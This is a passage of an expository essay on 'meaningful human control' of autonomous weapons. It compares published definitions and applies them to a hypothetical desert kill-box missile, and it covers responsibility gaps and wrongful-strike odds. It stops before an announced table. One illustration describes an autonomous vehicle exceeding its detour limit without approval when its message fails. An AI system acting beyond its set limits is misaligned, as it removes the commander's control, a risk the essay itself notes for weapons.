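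CNA also reviewed an incident in which a US Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy aircraft, and found that people could have prevented the error at several earlier points. Planners had not set up corridors for returning aircraft, the crew of an early-warning aircraft had not worked towards a shared picture of the airspace, and the battery had not consulted a higher headquarters that might have known more. A rule requiring a person to approve the launch would not have directly addressed any of these failures.

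This is strong evidence that early precautions prevent mistakes, but weaker evidence that they can replace a final look at the target, because soldiers and pilots in Afghanistan still took that look after the reforms. CNA recommended that governments concentrate less on human control and more on reducing attacks on the wrong people and objects. It suggested trying autonomous weapons first in places with few civilians and against targets that are easy to recognise, such as armoured vehicles. A commander could accept all of this and conclude that the desert missile is less likely than many other weapons to hit a civilian, but still not know whether it is under human control.

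After a 2024 conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, Roff returned to the subject in *Magnifying human confusion*, published by CERL, an American centre for ethics and the rule of law. Roff complained that the debate had misunderstood meaningful human control from the start, and that it meant "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". No one has ever had complete physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether an arrow or a nuclear missile. Roff therefore found talk of people in, on or above "the loop" unhelpful, including the Dutch "wider loop", and considered the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to mean essentially the same as meaningful human control.

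According to Roff, Moyes had insisted on control at the level of the attack to limit autonomous weapons in time and space, for instance with a geofence, an electronic boundary that the weapon may not cross. This seems to favour the desert missile, which has a boundary and a time limit, and it answers the objection that nobody can steer or recall the missile. But whether the missile is permissible then depends on the content of the rules. Roff imagined an autonomous combat aircraft that chooses its own targets and wrote that it might or might not meet the standard. One of the rules a force would have to apply is the 2016 requirement that a person judge each attack, and the most important term in that requirement is still undefined.

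### Is the concept too vague to regulate with?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Ten years later, the international lawyer Masoud Zamani argued in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the phrase had yet to produce a clear and enforceable standard for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Zamani attributed part of the problem to Article 36's first paper, which used the phrase both for a duty that applies to every attack and for the line between permitted and prohibited weapons.

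Later attempts to be precise created other problems. In a 2024 report, the UN Secretary-General collected the elements that states considered necessary, including sufficient information and the ability to limit targets, area and duration, to change a weapon's mission, and to interrupt or deactivate it. Zamani objected that such a list mixes legal duties with technical features and ignores the differences between weapons. Nobody can call back a munition once it is active, but a person has clearly launched it, so responsibility is relatively easy to assign. Applied strictly, the list would exclude the desert missile because it cannot be interrupted, however well the commander knew the area.

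Zamani concluded that meaningful human control suits the design and legal review of weapons better than decisions in battle. That may be right, but a commander about to launch a missile into a kill box would then need another test.

Article 36 answered critics who called "meaningful" vague by arguing that any other adjective, such as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient", would be just as vague until states agreed on the control they wanted. The group had chosen "meaningful" to mark what negotiators still had to define. This is a fair defence of a slogan, but it implies that the slogan cannot serve as a rule by itself.

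A better defence is that the law of war already depends on such terms. The rule of proportionality, for instance, gives no figure for "excessive" harm. Lawyers can apply it, though with much disagreement, because they can compare a long record of cases and military manuals. They have much less to consult on how many square kilometres one human decision may cover. A single figure might also be a mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* rejects uniform standards and argues that the human control needed depends on the weapon and how it is used.

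The most systematic attempt to make the concept usable is by Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Kwik collected definitions and partial definitions that governments, organisations and scholars had published between 2013 and 2021, looked for what they had in common, and arranged the results in the order in which a commander would need them:

1. *Awareness.* The commander understands the weapon, the place where it will operate and how the two will affect each other, including what the enemy may do to deceive it.
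2. *Weaponeering.* With this knowledge, the commander decides whether to use the weapon at all. Kwik considers this the most powerful form of control.
3. *Context control.* The commander restricts the weapon's settings, its area and its time, and may change the surroundings, for example by closing off terrain to civilian vehicles.
4. *Prediction.* Awareness and context control together allow the commander to foresee what the weapon will probably do.
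5. *Accountability.* A commander who could foresee a violation and launched the weapon anyway has both the knowledge and the causal role that responsibility requires.

This arrangement shows how one element can compensate for another. A commander who does not fully understand a weapon's software can confine the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter search. The desert case fits the scheme well, since clearing the area adds to awareness and limiting the search is context control. Kwik also explains that the commander cannot blame the missile, because choosing an unsuitable weapon, or failing to restrict it as a reasonable officer would, is a human act that causes the harm.

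The sources disagreed too strongly about live links to the weapon for Kwik to combine their views. Some held that a person must keep such a link in order to supervise the weapon and step in, while others denied that the law requires this. Kwik included the link as a disputed kind of context control, since a method that searches for common ground could hardly settle the question. Kwik also left it to later legal work to say how much intelligence about an area is enough, so a commander can use the framework to decide what to ask before launching the missile, but not to judge whether the answers are good enough.

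### The desert case under each definition

The definitions disagree more about intermediate cases than about clear ones. Suppose a drone operator sees a column of enemy tanks, and a minute later a missile searches the square kilometre around it. The commander knows why those vehicles are targets and what surrounds them, so probably only ICRAC, which demands a way to abort, would find too little control. If the weapon instead searched 10,000 square kilometres for two days, even the Dutch councils would object, because no commander could know whether civilians were present across that whole area for that long.

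The desert case falls between these extremes, and most verdicts on it depend on two disputed questions. The first is how large an "attack" can be before a single human decision no longer covers it. The second is how much a person must know about the context, including whether it is enough to know about the area or they must also know about the particular vehicle, and whether their information can date from before the launch. The demand for a live link is part of the second question, because the link is meant to let someone act on what has changed since that information was gathered.

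The table assumes that the clearance was careful, the missile is well tested, the commander is trained, and nobody can contact the missile after launch.

| Definition | Desert case | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Not satisfied | People need to know "why any specific object has been suggested as a target", but nobody learns which vehicle the missile has found. |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Not satisfied | The commander must have "full" awareness of the target area and be able to abort the attack. |
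| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Undetermined | The commander needs "sufficient information" to ensure lawfulness, which depends on whether the law requires a check of the particular vehicle. |
| AIV/CAVV, 2015 | Satisfied | People set the target type, area and time, and make an informed decision to deploy. |
| Article 36, 2016 | Undetermined | The area must be "reasonably bounded" and known to the commander, with no size given. |
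| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Undetermined | A person must judge each attack at the tactical level, but the limits of an attack are open. |
| Ekelhof, 2018 | Undetermined | The organisation as a whole must control critical targeting decisions, with no threshold given. |
| CNA, 2018 | Undetermined | Safeguards across the targeting process must keep mistaken attacks rare, which depends on evidence about the missile and the clearance. |
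| Kwik, 2022 | Undetermined | The missile meets the other elements, but whether control requires a live link is in dispute. |
| Roff, 2024 | Undetermined | Use must follow established processes and rules, whose content remains to be settled. |

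## What makes control more than setting limits in advance

Most of these definitions list things a commander must know or do without explaining why they amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started from the older question of what makes people responsible for their own actions. They arrived at two conditions, tracking and tracing, which *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) calls the standard account of meaningful human control.

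### Guidance control

Upbringing, biology and circumstances help cause everything people do, but many philosophers think people can still be responsible for their actions. These philosophers must explain how a responsible action differs from a compulsive one, since both have causes. In 1998, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that the difference is guidance control. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have led to a different action. The process must also be the person's own, meaning they understand how their decisions affect the world and that others may hold them to account.

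Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse in the street and know that they ought to help, but still be unable to leave the house, so the reason to help makes no difference to what they do. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result.

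With the coin, part of the process lies outside the person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to weapons by treating the weapon, the people who design and use it, and the rules those people follow as one process through which humans act. Tracking is their version of the requirement that the process respond to reasons, and tracing is their version of the requirement that somebody own the process.

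### Tracking: which reasons make a difference

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour varies with the relevant moral reasons and the facts behind them. We can test this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different, an approach that comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes. But it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

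Another of their examples is a British ship's defensive gun that classified an incoming Argentine missile as friendly because allies used the same type. The history is doubtful, since they set the story in the Falklands War and the Royal Navy acquired that gun only afterwards. But the desert missile could make the same kind of error. Whether a missile is friendly depends on who fired it, and the gun could detect only its type.

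On its own, the desert missile responds to two facts, a vehicle's location and its signature. It would not strike a vehicle that was outside the box or looked like a lorry, but it would strike a tank in the box that belonged to the commander's own side. However, the tracking condition applies to the whole system, including the staff. If there had been a village in the box, the staff would have seen it and cancelled the launch, so the system would have responded to a reason that the missile cannot detect.

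Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of solution. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if engineers give it a separate lane. This is probably the best philosophical support for clearing a kill box, because it means a simple weapon can be acceptable in simple surroundings.

The clearance must also pass the test. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagines a soldier whose normally reliable video feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are there. The soldier's belief is true and well supported, but the soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Similarly, an enemy might replay old footage of an empty desert on a day when the desert happens to be empty. A strike based on that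 footage would harm no civilians, but only by luck.

How much procedures can help depends on what the missile cannot detect. Suppose the tank's crew climb out with their hands up 12 minutes into the search. No patrol or drone flight before launch could have discovered this surrender. The staff could drop leaflets telling crews to surrender by walking well away from their vehicles, which might save some of them. Otherwise the system would need a sensor that recognises surrender, or a person watching who can abort the attack.

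Some armies carry their wounded in converted tanks. These ambulances keep much of a tank's signature, and the law protects them while they do only medical work. Procedure can help protect them, because intelligence staff can find out long before launch whether the enemy has such vehicles, and the commander can then choose a different weapon. But a commander who knows that the enemy has six of them still does not know whether one is in the box today.

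A refugee convoy that drives into the box may contain nothing that resembles a tank, but the missile could still hit a real tank at the roadside while buses are passing it, because the target profile doesn't cover what is around the target. The missing reason is proportionality, and procedure can supply more of it than in the other two cases because a convoy is visible before it arrives. At 40 km/h, a convoy would cover about 13 km during a 20-minute search. To be sure at launch that none could arrive during the search, the staff would have to watch the box and everything within 13 km of it, nearly 1,200 square kilometres in all, or about twelve times the area of the box. In a desert with two roads, however, they might only need to block the roads.

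Procedure can therefore make up for what the missile cannot detect if the staff can establish the relevant fact before launch and it will still be true when the search ends. The absence of civilians can meet both conditions in a remote desert, but an enemy crew's willingness to go on fighting cannot.

Artillery shells can't respond to surrender either, and Devitt notes that people have long accepted such limits. If a child walks into a building after launch, they regard the death as terrible but not immoral, provided the attackers did the best they could with what they knew. Devitt adds that control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between the decision and the impact, and on what could go wrong in between. A shell typically lands within about a minute at a place a person chose, while the desert missile may strike 20 minutes after the last human decision, at a place nobody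 chose. The tracking condition is therefore a reason to keep the search short, and we don't have to settle how large a single "attack" can be to accept it.

The condition also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they must be human reasons, but they could be those of designers or legislators rather than the commander's. They even hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants. On this view, control is necessary for a morally acceptable attack but does not guarantee one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up a stricter view, on which the system must respond to the reasons that ought to count, not just those that move the person in charge. If only the commander's own concerns matter, a commander who does not care about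 surrender loses no control when the missile does not respond to the crew's surrender.

### Tracing: who understands the weapon and owns the result

A drunk driver may be unable to choose responsibly at the moment of a crash and still be to blame, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers call this tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision. The idea suits the desert missile well, since every human decision comes before the strike. Tracing can also lead to somebody else, such as a person who tampered with the brakes.

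Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

This condition can fail even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. Suppose the engineers know that the desert missile sometimes mistakes a large bulldozer for a tank, but assume commanders will work out where to use it. The commander accepts responsibility for the launch but has never heard about the bulldozers. Nobody satisfies the condition, because each has only half of the understanding it requires.

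Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this point against Roorda, who argued in 2016 that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. According to Roorda, a commander who follows the procedures will use such a weapon only where it behaves as intended, and one who does not is plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person close to the strike in space or time, but they doubt that a formal duty gives commanders the understanding they need. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before each use, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately. They also cite research suggesting that people who rely on computers feel less responsible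 for the outcome.

None of this shows that the desert commander must fail. The missile is fairly simple, and a commander could learn its error rates and the conditions that raise them. Tracing requires training and honest test results, which an army can provide.

### Who answers for a death in a cleared box

Suppose the staff watched the box for two days, questioned people in the nearest villages and found no sign of anyone there, but a scrap dealer was camping in a gully. While the missile was searching for targets, the dealer drove out towing the hull of a tank from an earlier war, and the missile matched the hull to a target and struck. The staff would be at fault if they had skipped a patrol, as would the engineers if they had hidden a bad test result, but suppose that everyone took reasonable care.

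*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how autonomous weapons could produce one. The commander can plead that the error was unforeseeable. Engineers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can plead that their roles were limited and that it was impossible to test the weapon for every battlefield. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, and perhaps none of these people had either. An act that would be a war crime if a soldier committed it would then have no perpetrator.

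Having nobody to blame is one of four gaps that *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists, drawing on Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. The others are having nobody who can explain the event to those affected, nobody who can explain it to the public, and nobody in a position to prevent the harm. In the desert, explaining the strike is a practical problem because the missile does not report what it found and is destroyed on impact. Unless someone inspects the wreck, the commander may record the scrap dealer as a tank.

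The main reply is that whoever accepted the risk must answer for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two versions of this reply. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make killing permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the damage. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. On this view, the outcome can be a probability, so by deciding whether to launch, the desert commander controls whether anyone in the area faces, say, a one in 10,000 chance of being killed by mistake.

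Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the commander must be confident of having an accurate picture of the battlefield, and that this confidence falls as the surroundings become more cluttered. The objection is strong for a city, where groups of soldiers, civilians and machines interact quickly, but much weaker for an empty desert under observation. The commander there can reasonably be asked to justify the risk to the scrap dealer's family, and may have been wrong to accept it.

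Being answerable still falls short of being guilty of a crime. But a gunner who fired at the same hull in good faith would not be guilty either, so the autonomous weapon did not create this gap. The surrendering crew are a different case, because a gunner who sees their raised hands and fires anyway commits a war crime. The missile can cause the same deaths without anyone knowing that the crew were surrendering. The commander knew only that some crew might surrender at some point.

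The usual rules on commanders do not solve this. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be liable for crimes that they should have known about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that reading a missile's documentation is not enough to show that a commander should have known what the missile would do, because a fast machine may produce no warning before the harm occurs. The paper accepts that responsibility can shift back to the decision to authorise the weapon, but as a matter of the state's responsibility for its organs.

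The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would answer for harm by autonomous weapons because no individual has the required intent. This would at least give victims someone to claim from. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace punishment, since the two serve different purposes. Simply declaring the commander guilty would be no better. It could make the commander what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls a "moral crumple zone", a person near a system who absorbs the blame for failures that the wider organisation produced. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* instead describes a control gap, which designers close by building systems with a morally acceptable level of risk rather than by finding someone to blame. This approach seems more useful for the surrendering crew because it focuses on what could have stopped the missile.

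### Three human roles and a strict default

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for people from the arguments about law, responsibility and dignity. First, a person must act as a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm. Second, a person must attract accountability by having close enough control for a court to hold them responsible. Third, a person must exercise moral agency, so that no machine decides on the life, physical integrity or property of people in the war, including enemy soldiers.

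Clearing the box in advance prevents much of the harm that a human fail-safe would be there to stop, and a well-informed commander can be held at least partly accountable. Moral agency is harder to provide, because no person decides whether to attack the crew of a particular tank.

To say how much control each weapon needs, the two use a scale that they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, set out five levels:

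1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people defined at activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A weapon may operate with less human control only if states have agreed on an exception for that type of weapon and use. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule that depends on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. For example, level 4 could be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming shells. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm counts in favour of levels 1 and 2, because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

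One of the exceptions Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest is close to the desert case. For targets with people inside, in places such as deserts or the high seas where there are no civilians, they would accept level 3, which is less control than they usually require. Even there, they want a person to approve each target to check whether anyone is hors de combat.

The desert missile operates at level 5, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control. They call such limits "boxed autonomy" and accept them only if the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a person. Brimstone's search of a kill box does not meet this standard, though they admit it is a borderline case. Brimstone cannot loiter, so a missile that searches for 20 minutes would presumably fall further short.

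To support this verdict, they note that Britain found the autonomous version of Brimstone incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. This is weak evidence about deserts, because British forces in Afghanistan were fighting among civilians, and the same rules might have allowed that version in an empty area.

The strict default also has drawbacks. Any weapon that states have not discussed would need level 1 or 2, even if it was safer than the weapons it replaced, and a few governments could delay an exception for years. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept these drawbacks because they think nobody can yet reliably predict how such weapons will behave. Their caution is easier to justify for a new weapon that learns than for a simple missile with a long test record.

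### Orders given beforehand

Because soldiers often act on orders from someone who cannot see them, some writers argue that command, not control, is the right model for autonomous weapons. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, criticises the usual picture of a fully autonomous weapon for ignoring military planning and design. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* would also count control by designers and by a campaign planner who allows autonomous strikes only in remote areas.

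*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) turns this idea into a procedure. Patients can write an advance care directive to tell doctors what treatment to give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. Devitt proposes a similar "advance control directive" for machines that will act when nobody can intervene. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so that a person can follow them. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records it must keep. It would also state who is responsible for which functions.

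Signing such a directive does not by itself make the commander responsible. Devitt also requires the commander to decide freely, know the relevant facts and have the skills for the task, including the ability to reason about probabilities. A commander who received only part of the information would be like a patient whose doctor had misled them. Devitt argues that an autonomous weapon should have a directive if its use is justified, but does not claim that any particular weapon is justified.

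For the desert missile, a directive would do much to satisfy the tracing condition. The engineers would have to write down the problem with bulldozers, and the commander would have to read it before accepting responsibility. The tracking condition is harder to satisfy. Devitt admits that considerable evidence counts against medical directives, which often fail to affect the outcomes that matter because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind. But the battlefield can still change. In Devitt's scheme, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. A directive could include the instruction "do not attack a crew that has surrendered", but a missile that measures only heat and radar returns could not apply it.

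Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take the comparison with soldiers further in *Meaningful Human Command*. They want commanders to direct machines as they direct subordinates under mission command, an approach with Prussian roots in which the commander states the purpose, limits and desired result and leaves the method to the subordinate. They argue that there is no responsibility gap, because people always make a chain of decisions before they deploy a weapon, so "a chain of responsibility is always present".

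The chain of decisions exists, but it is not enough to determine who is responsible. The engineers and the commander in the bulldozer example are all part of an unbroken chain, yet none of them understands enough to meet the tracing condition.

The model also fits the desert missile poorly, because Hepworth and colleagues require a machine that has enough autonomy to interpret a commander's intent and can communicate in both directions. The missile can do neither. Their argument therefore supports a more capable weapon rather than a simple one in a cleared box.

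They illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to ask before making any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway because the commander's main aim is to save the soldier, and the commander later approves. Most people would probably want an ambulance driver to do the same. But if the commander's aim was to destroy enemy armour, a missile with similar freedom might follow a retreating tank out of the kill box and continue the attack in an area that nobody had cleared.

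## The argument that an empty area is enough

The desert missile has no such freedom, because it can neither leave the box nor reinterpret its orders. Its defenders rely instead on the people who emptied the area. Their argument has five steps:

1. The objection to a weapon that finds its own targets is the risk that it will hit people or things it must not hit.
2. Military procedure can get those people and things out of an area and keep them out until the search ends.
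3. A person chooses the area, the length of the search and the target category.
4. The commander may lawfully attack whatever then matches the target profile inside the area.
5. Nobody therefore needs to inspect the individual target.

This list is a reconstruction, and most people who defend parts of it would add conditions. But the reasoning is sound if the first four steps are true. An inspection is useful only if it might change the decision. If everything in the box that resembles a tank is an enemy tank that the commander may attack, a person who inspected one would learn nothing that could make them hold fire.

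Some people will reject the first step, for instance because they think a person ought to decide on each killing, and clearing the area won't change their minds. The second step may be true, or close enough, for civilians and friendly troops, but it fails for an enemy crew that surrenders during the search, since nobody can remove them beforehand.

### The strongest version

No commander can guarantee that a desert is empty, so the argument is stronger if it compares risks. Suppose pilots who inspect every vehicle in an area with ordinary traffic hit a civilian vehicle in one mission out of 50, and missiles searching cleared areas do so in one out of 500. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, a force that sent pilots instead of missiles would kill more civilians.

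People do make such mistakes after looking. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher recall that in 1994 American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq after making a close visual pass and mistaking them for Iraqi helicopters. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught international law at the US Naval War College, argue that an autonomous weapon may not be held to a stricter legal standard than one that people operate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons on the ground that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and overlook how forces develop and deploy these weapons.

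Defenders can also point to the fall in civilian casualties that CNA found in Afghanistan after planners did more of the work before an attack. On this view, the commander still exercises judgement, but earlier and on a different question. Paul Scharre writes in *Conduct of Hostilities* that a person launching an autonomous weapon asks whether force will be lawful against whatever the weapon selects in that environment, rather than against a target the person has picked. Scharre does not think this makes the weapon inherently unlawful, and a commander who knows both the missile and the desert well may be able to answer with confidence.

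The comparison between pilots and missiles leaves out a third option, clearing the area and inspecting the vehicle as well. Doing both should be safer than doing either alone. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the inspection would add very little, or that its drawbacks would outweigh the benefit. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, that waiting for a person may be too slow, and that a single remotely piloted aircraft can occupy scores of people. These are good reasons to skip the inspection in a war against a well-equipped army, but they are much weaker if a drone is already circling over the box with a working video link.

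### Two legal versions

Human Rights Watch called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants can be lawful in some places, because "[n]ot all battlespaces contain civilians or civilian objects". Their examples are an attack on a tank formation in remote desert and the use of such weapons from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. They compared such a weapon to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The Scuds were too inaccurate to use lawfully against cities, but Iraq could lawfully have aimed them at troops in open desert.

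This is a strong argument against a ban, since the law prohibits a weapon as indiscriminate only if nobody could use it discriminately in the circumstances it was designed for. It is a weaker defence of a particular launch, because the fact that some desert is empty enough does not establish that the one being targeted is. The tank formation in the example is also already there, whereas a commander launching a weapon into the desert may only hope that it finds a tank.

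Schmitt and Thurnher also attach conditions. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets must have a geographical limit, so that it does not stray to where civilians are, and arguably a time limit, because few areas are always free of them. The attacker must, if feasible, use any available sensor that would improve identification, such as a drone sent to narrow down the enemy's location before the launch. And the attacker may not use the autonomous weapon at all if another available weapon would cause less civilian harm with the same prospect of success and no significant risk to its operator. This condition may be the hardest for the desert commander to meet. If a crewed aircraft or a laser-guided missile could destroy the tank just as safely, with less risk to any civilian the staff have missed, using the desert missile would be unlawful even in a carefully cleared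 box.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, gives a second version of the argument in *New technologies and warfare* (2012). He argues that a machine may be able to detect the features of a tank, but the law also requires someone to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and whether the chosen method minimises it. Boothby doubts that software can make these judgements and asks whether people can make them before the launch.

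Planners would begin with pattern-of-life data, which record who normally moves through an area and when. From these data, they estimate how many civilians would be killed or injured if the aircraft attacked the planned class of target in that area during that period with the weapons on board. They already know the rough military value of destroying such a target, because they chose the class. If the area is remote desert, steppe or ocean, the expected harm may be close to zero and the judgement easy. Boothby would allow the same reasoning for a less remote place if the data clearly show that civilians will stay away for the length of the search.

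Boothby requires more than an empty area, however. The weapon must also distinguish adequately between military and civilian objects, and its users must take every precaution that the law requires. They cannot claim that a precaution was impractical because no person was present at the final decision, since they could have attacked in another way. Boothby rules out attacks in congested cities, where nobody can predict the harm well enough in advance. He also rules out attacks on individual people, because in 2012 he knew of no system that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A tank counts as an object for this purpose, even with a crew inside.

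Schmitt and Thurnher could accept a missile with a crude seeker in a sufficiently empty place, while Boothby would want a better seeker even there. Boothby's rule is safer, because a seeker that recognises buses gives some protection if the pattern-of-life data are wrong.

### Low clutter is not the same as empty

The British doctrine note that provoked Article 36 contains a third version of the argument, which relies on "low clutter environments" instead of empty ones. Elsewhere in the note, the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) writes that machines can recognise some objects fairly simply, such as a tank in an uncluttered setting, but that others are difficult, such as one person in a crowd or one particular vehicle in a queue of traffic.

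Clutter is anything that makes a target hard for a sensor to pick out, and it is separate from the presence of civilians. A lorry alone on a bare plain is in a low-clutter environment but may be carrying a family. An old firing range full of rocks and wrecks is highly cluttered, even if there is no civilian within 50 km. Low clutter makes it easier for the missile's sensor to identify objects, while clearing the area reduces the number of civilian objects it can detect. The desert case is attractive because deserts often have both low clutter and few civilian objects, but a commander who has established only one should not assume the other.

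The ministry was more cautious than its best-known sentences suggest. It wrote that a weapon probably becomes less predictable as its mission and surroundings become more complex, and it expected data from existing missiles such as Brimstone to help little with long missions in cluttered cities and coastal waters. On such missions, the legally responsible person would therefore have to supervise throughout, using a two-way link to the aircraft, though the link would not need to be continuous. By this standard, a weapon that patrolled a coast for two days would need a link, but the desert missile perhaps would not, because its search is short and its surroundings are simple.

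The note is also weak evidence of British policy, then or now. Shields writes in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review in the RAF's journal, that such documents go through less rigorous staff work than formal doctrine and can serve to open a debate. The ministry has since withdrawn both the note and its replacement, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*.

### The sea, where recognition is easier and clearing is harder

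The high seas look even emptier than a desert. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When robots rule the waves*, a study of the ethics of armed uncrewed ships and submarines, agree that there are comparatively few civilians there. They also think that radar and sonar distinguish warships from civilian ships better than sensors on land distinguish soldiers from civilians. The case is strongest for submarine warfare, because few civilian submarines are as large as military ones or sound like them, and those few work mainly around oil rigs and undersea cables.

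But it is hard to keep civilians out of an area of ocean. The sea has no villages to evacuate or roads to block, trade has to continue in wartime, and neutral ships have a right to sail there. Sparrow and Lucas also worry that crews would refuse to enter waters where autonomous weapons were operating, even if the chance of an accident was extremely small. A navy's box could then be empty because the navy had frightened merchant ships out of waters they were entitled to use. Existing law already addresses this concern for drifting mines, which must disarm themselves within an hour even though any particular ship is unlikely to hit one.

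CAPTOR, a moored device that launches a torpedo when it detects the sound of an enemy submarine, is a precedent for accepting weapons that select their own targets. Versions of it have been in use since 1979 without much international protest. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that this shows general acceptance, because CAPTOR stays in one place, threatens only submarines and has not yet killed a civilian.

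Although civilians are few at sea, Sparrow and Lucas see four kinds of ship that an autonomous weapon might wrongly attack:

- *A neutral warship.* It has guns and the right tonnage but belongs to a country outside the war, so the weapon would have to work out its nationality, perhaps from its past movements.
- *A ship that has surrendered.* Ships signal this with lights, flags or a change of posture, which a machine may not understand.
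- *A ship too badly damaged to fight.* It may also be unable to signal.
- *A merchant ship.* Whether it is a lawful target can depend on whether it is carrying enemy troops, which a sensor outside the hull may not be able to detect.

Of the four cases, removing civilians helps only with the merchant ship. The neutral warship is like a friendly tank that takes a wrong turn into the kill box. Both match the weapon's target profile, and only good information about who is in the area can protect them.

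Sparrow and Lucas also raise an objection to the last step of the argument, that nobody needs to look. The law requires feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own people. An uncrewed submarine has nobody on board, so it could surface, drop sensor buoys or switch on its active sonar to get a better look, even at the risk of revealing its position. It might even have to wait for a person to approve the attack. In its strictest form, this reasoning would make fully autonomous attacks unethical. Sparrow and Lucas mention two replies. Losing an expensive vessel is itself a military setback, and it could endanger friendly crews who were counting on that vessel. Neither reply helps much if the weapon is a cheap drone. If a commander could send one to look at the vehicle in the desert and risk only the drone, it would be hard to call the look unfeasible.

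### How often a cleared area still ends in a wrongful strike

Most of these writers assume that some areas are empty or nearly empty. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much can go wrong if staff are usually, but not always, right about which areas those are.

Suppose clearing fails in 2% of missions. When it fails, there are 20 civilian vehicles in the box and no tank. The missile examines each vehicle with a probability of 0.8, since it may not fly close enough to all of them. It wrongly accepts 5% of the vehicles it examines and attacks the first one it accepts.

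The chance that the missile would accept any given vehicle as a target is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the chance that it would not is 0.96. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts none of the 20 vehicles is 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44. It therefore hits a civilian vehicle in about 56% of failed clearances. Clearing fails in 2% of missions, so this happens in about 1.1% of all missions. Over 100 independent missions, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁰⁰, or about 67%.

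The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

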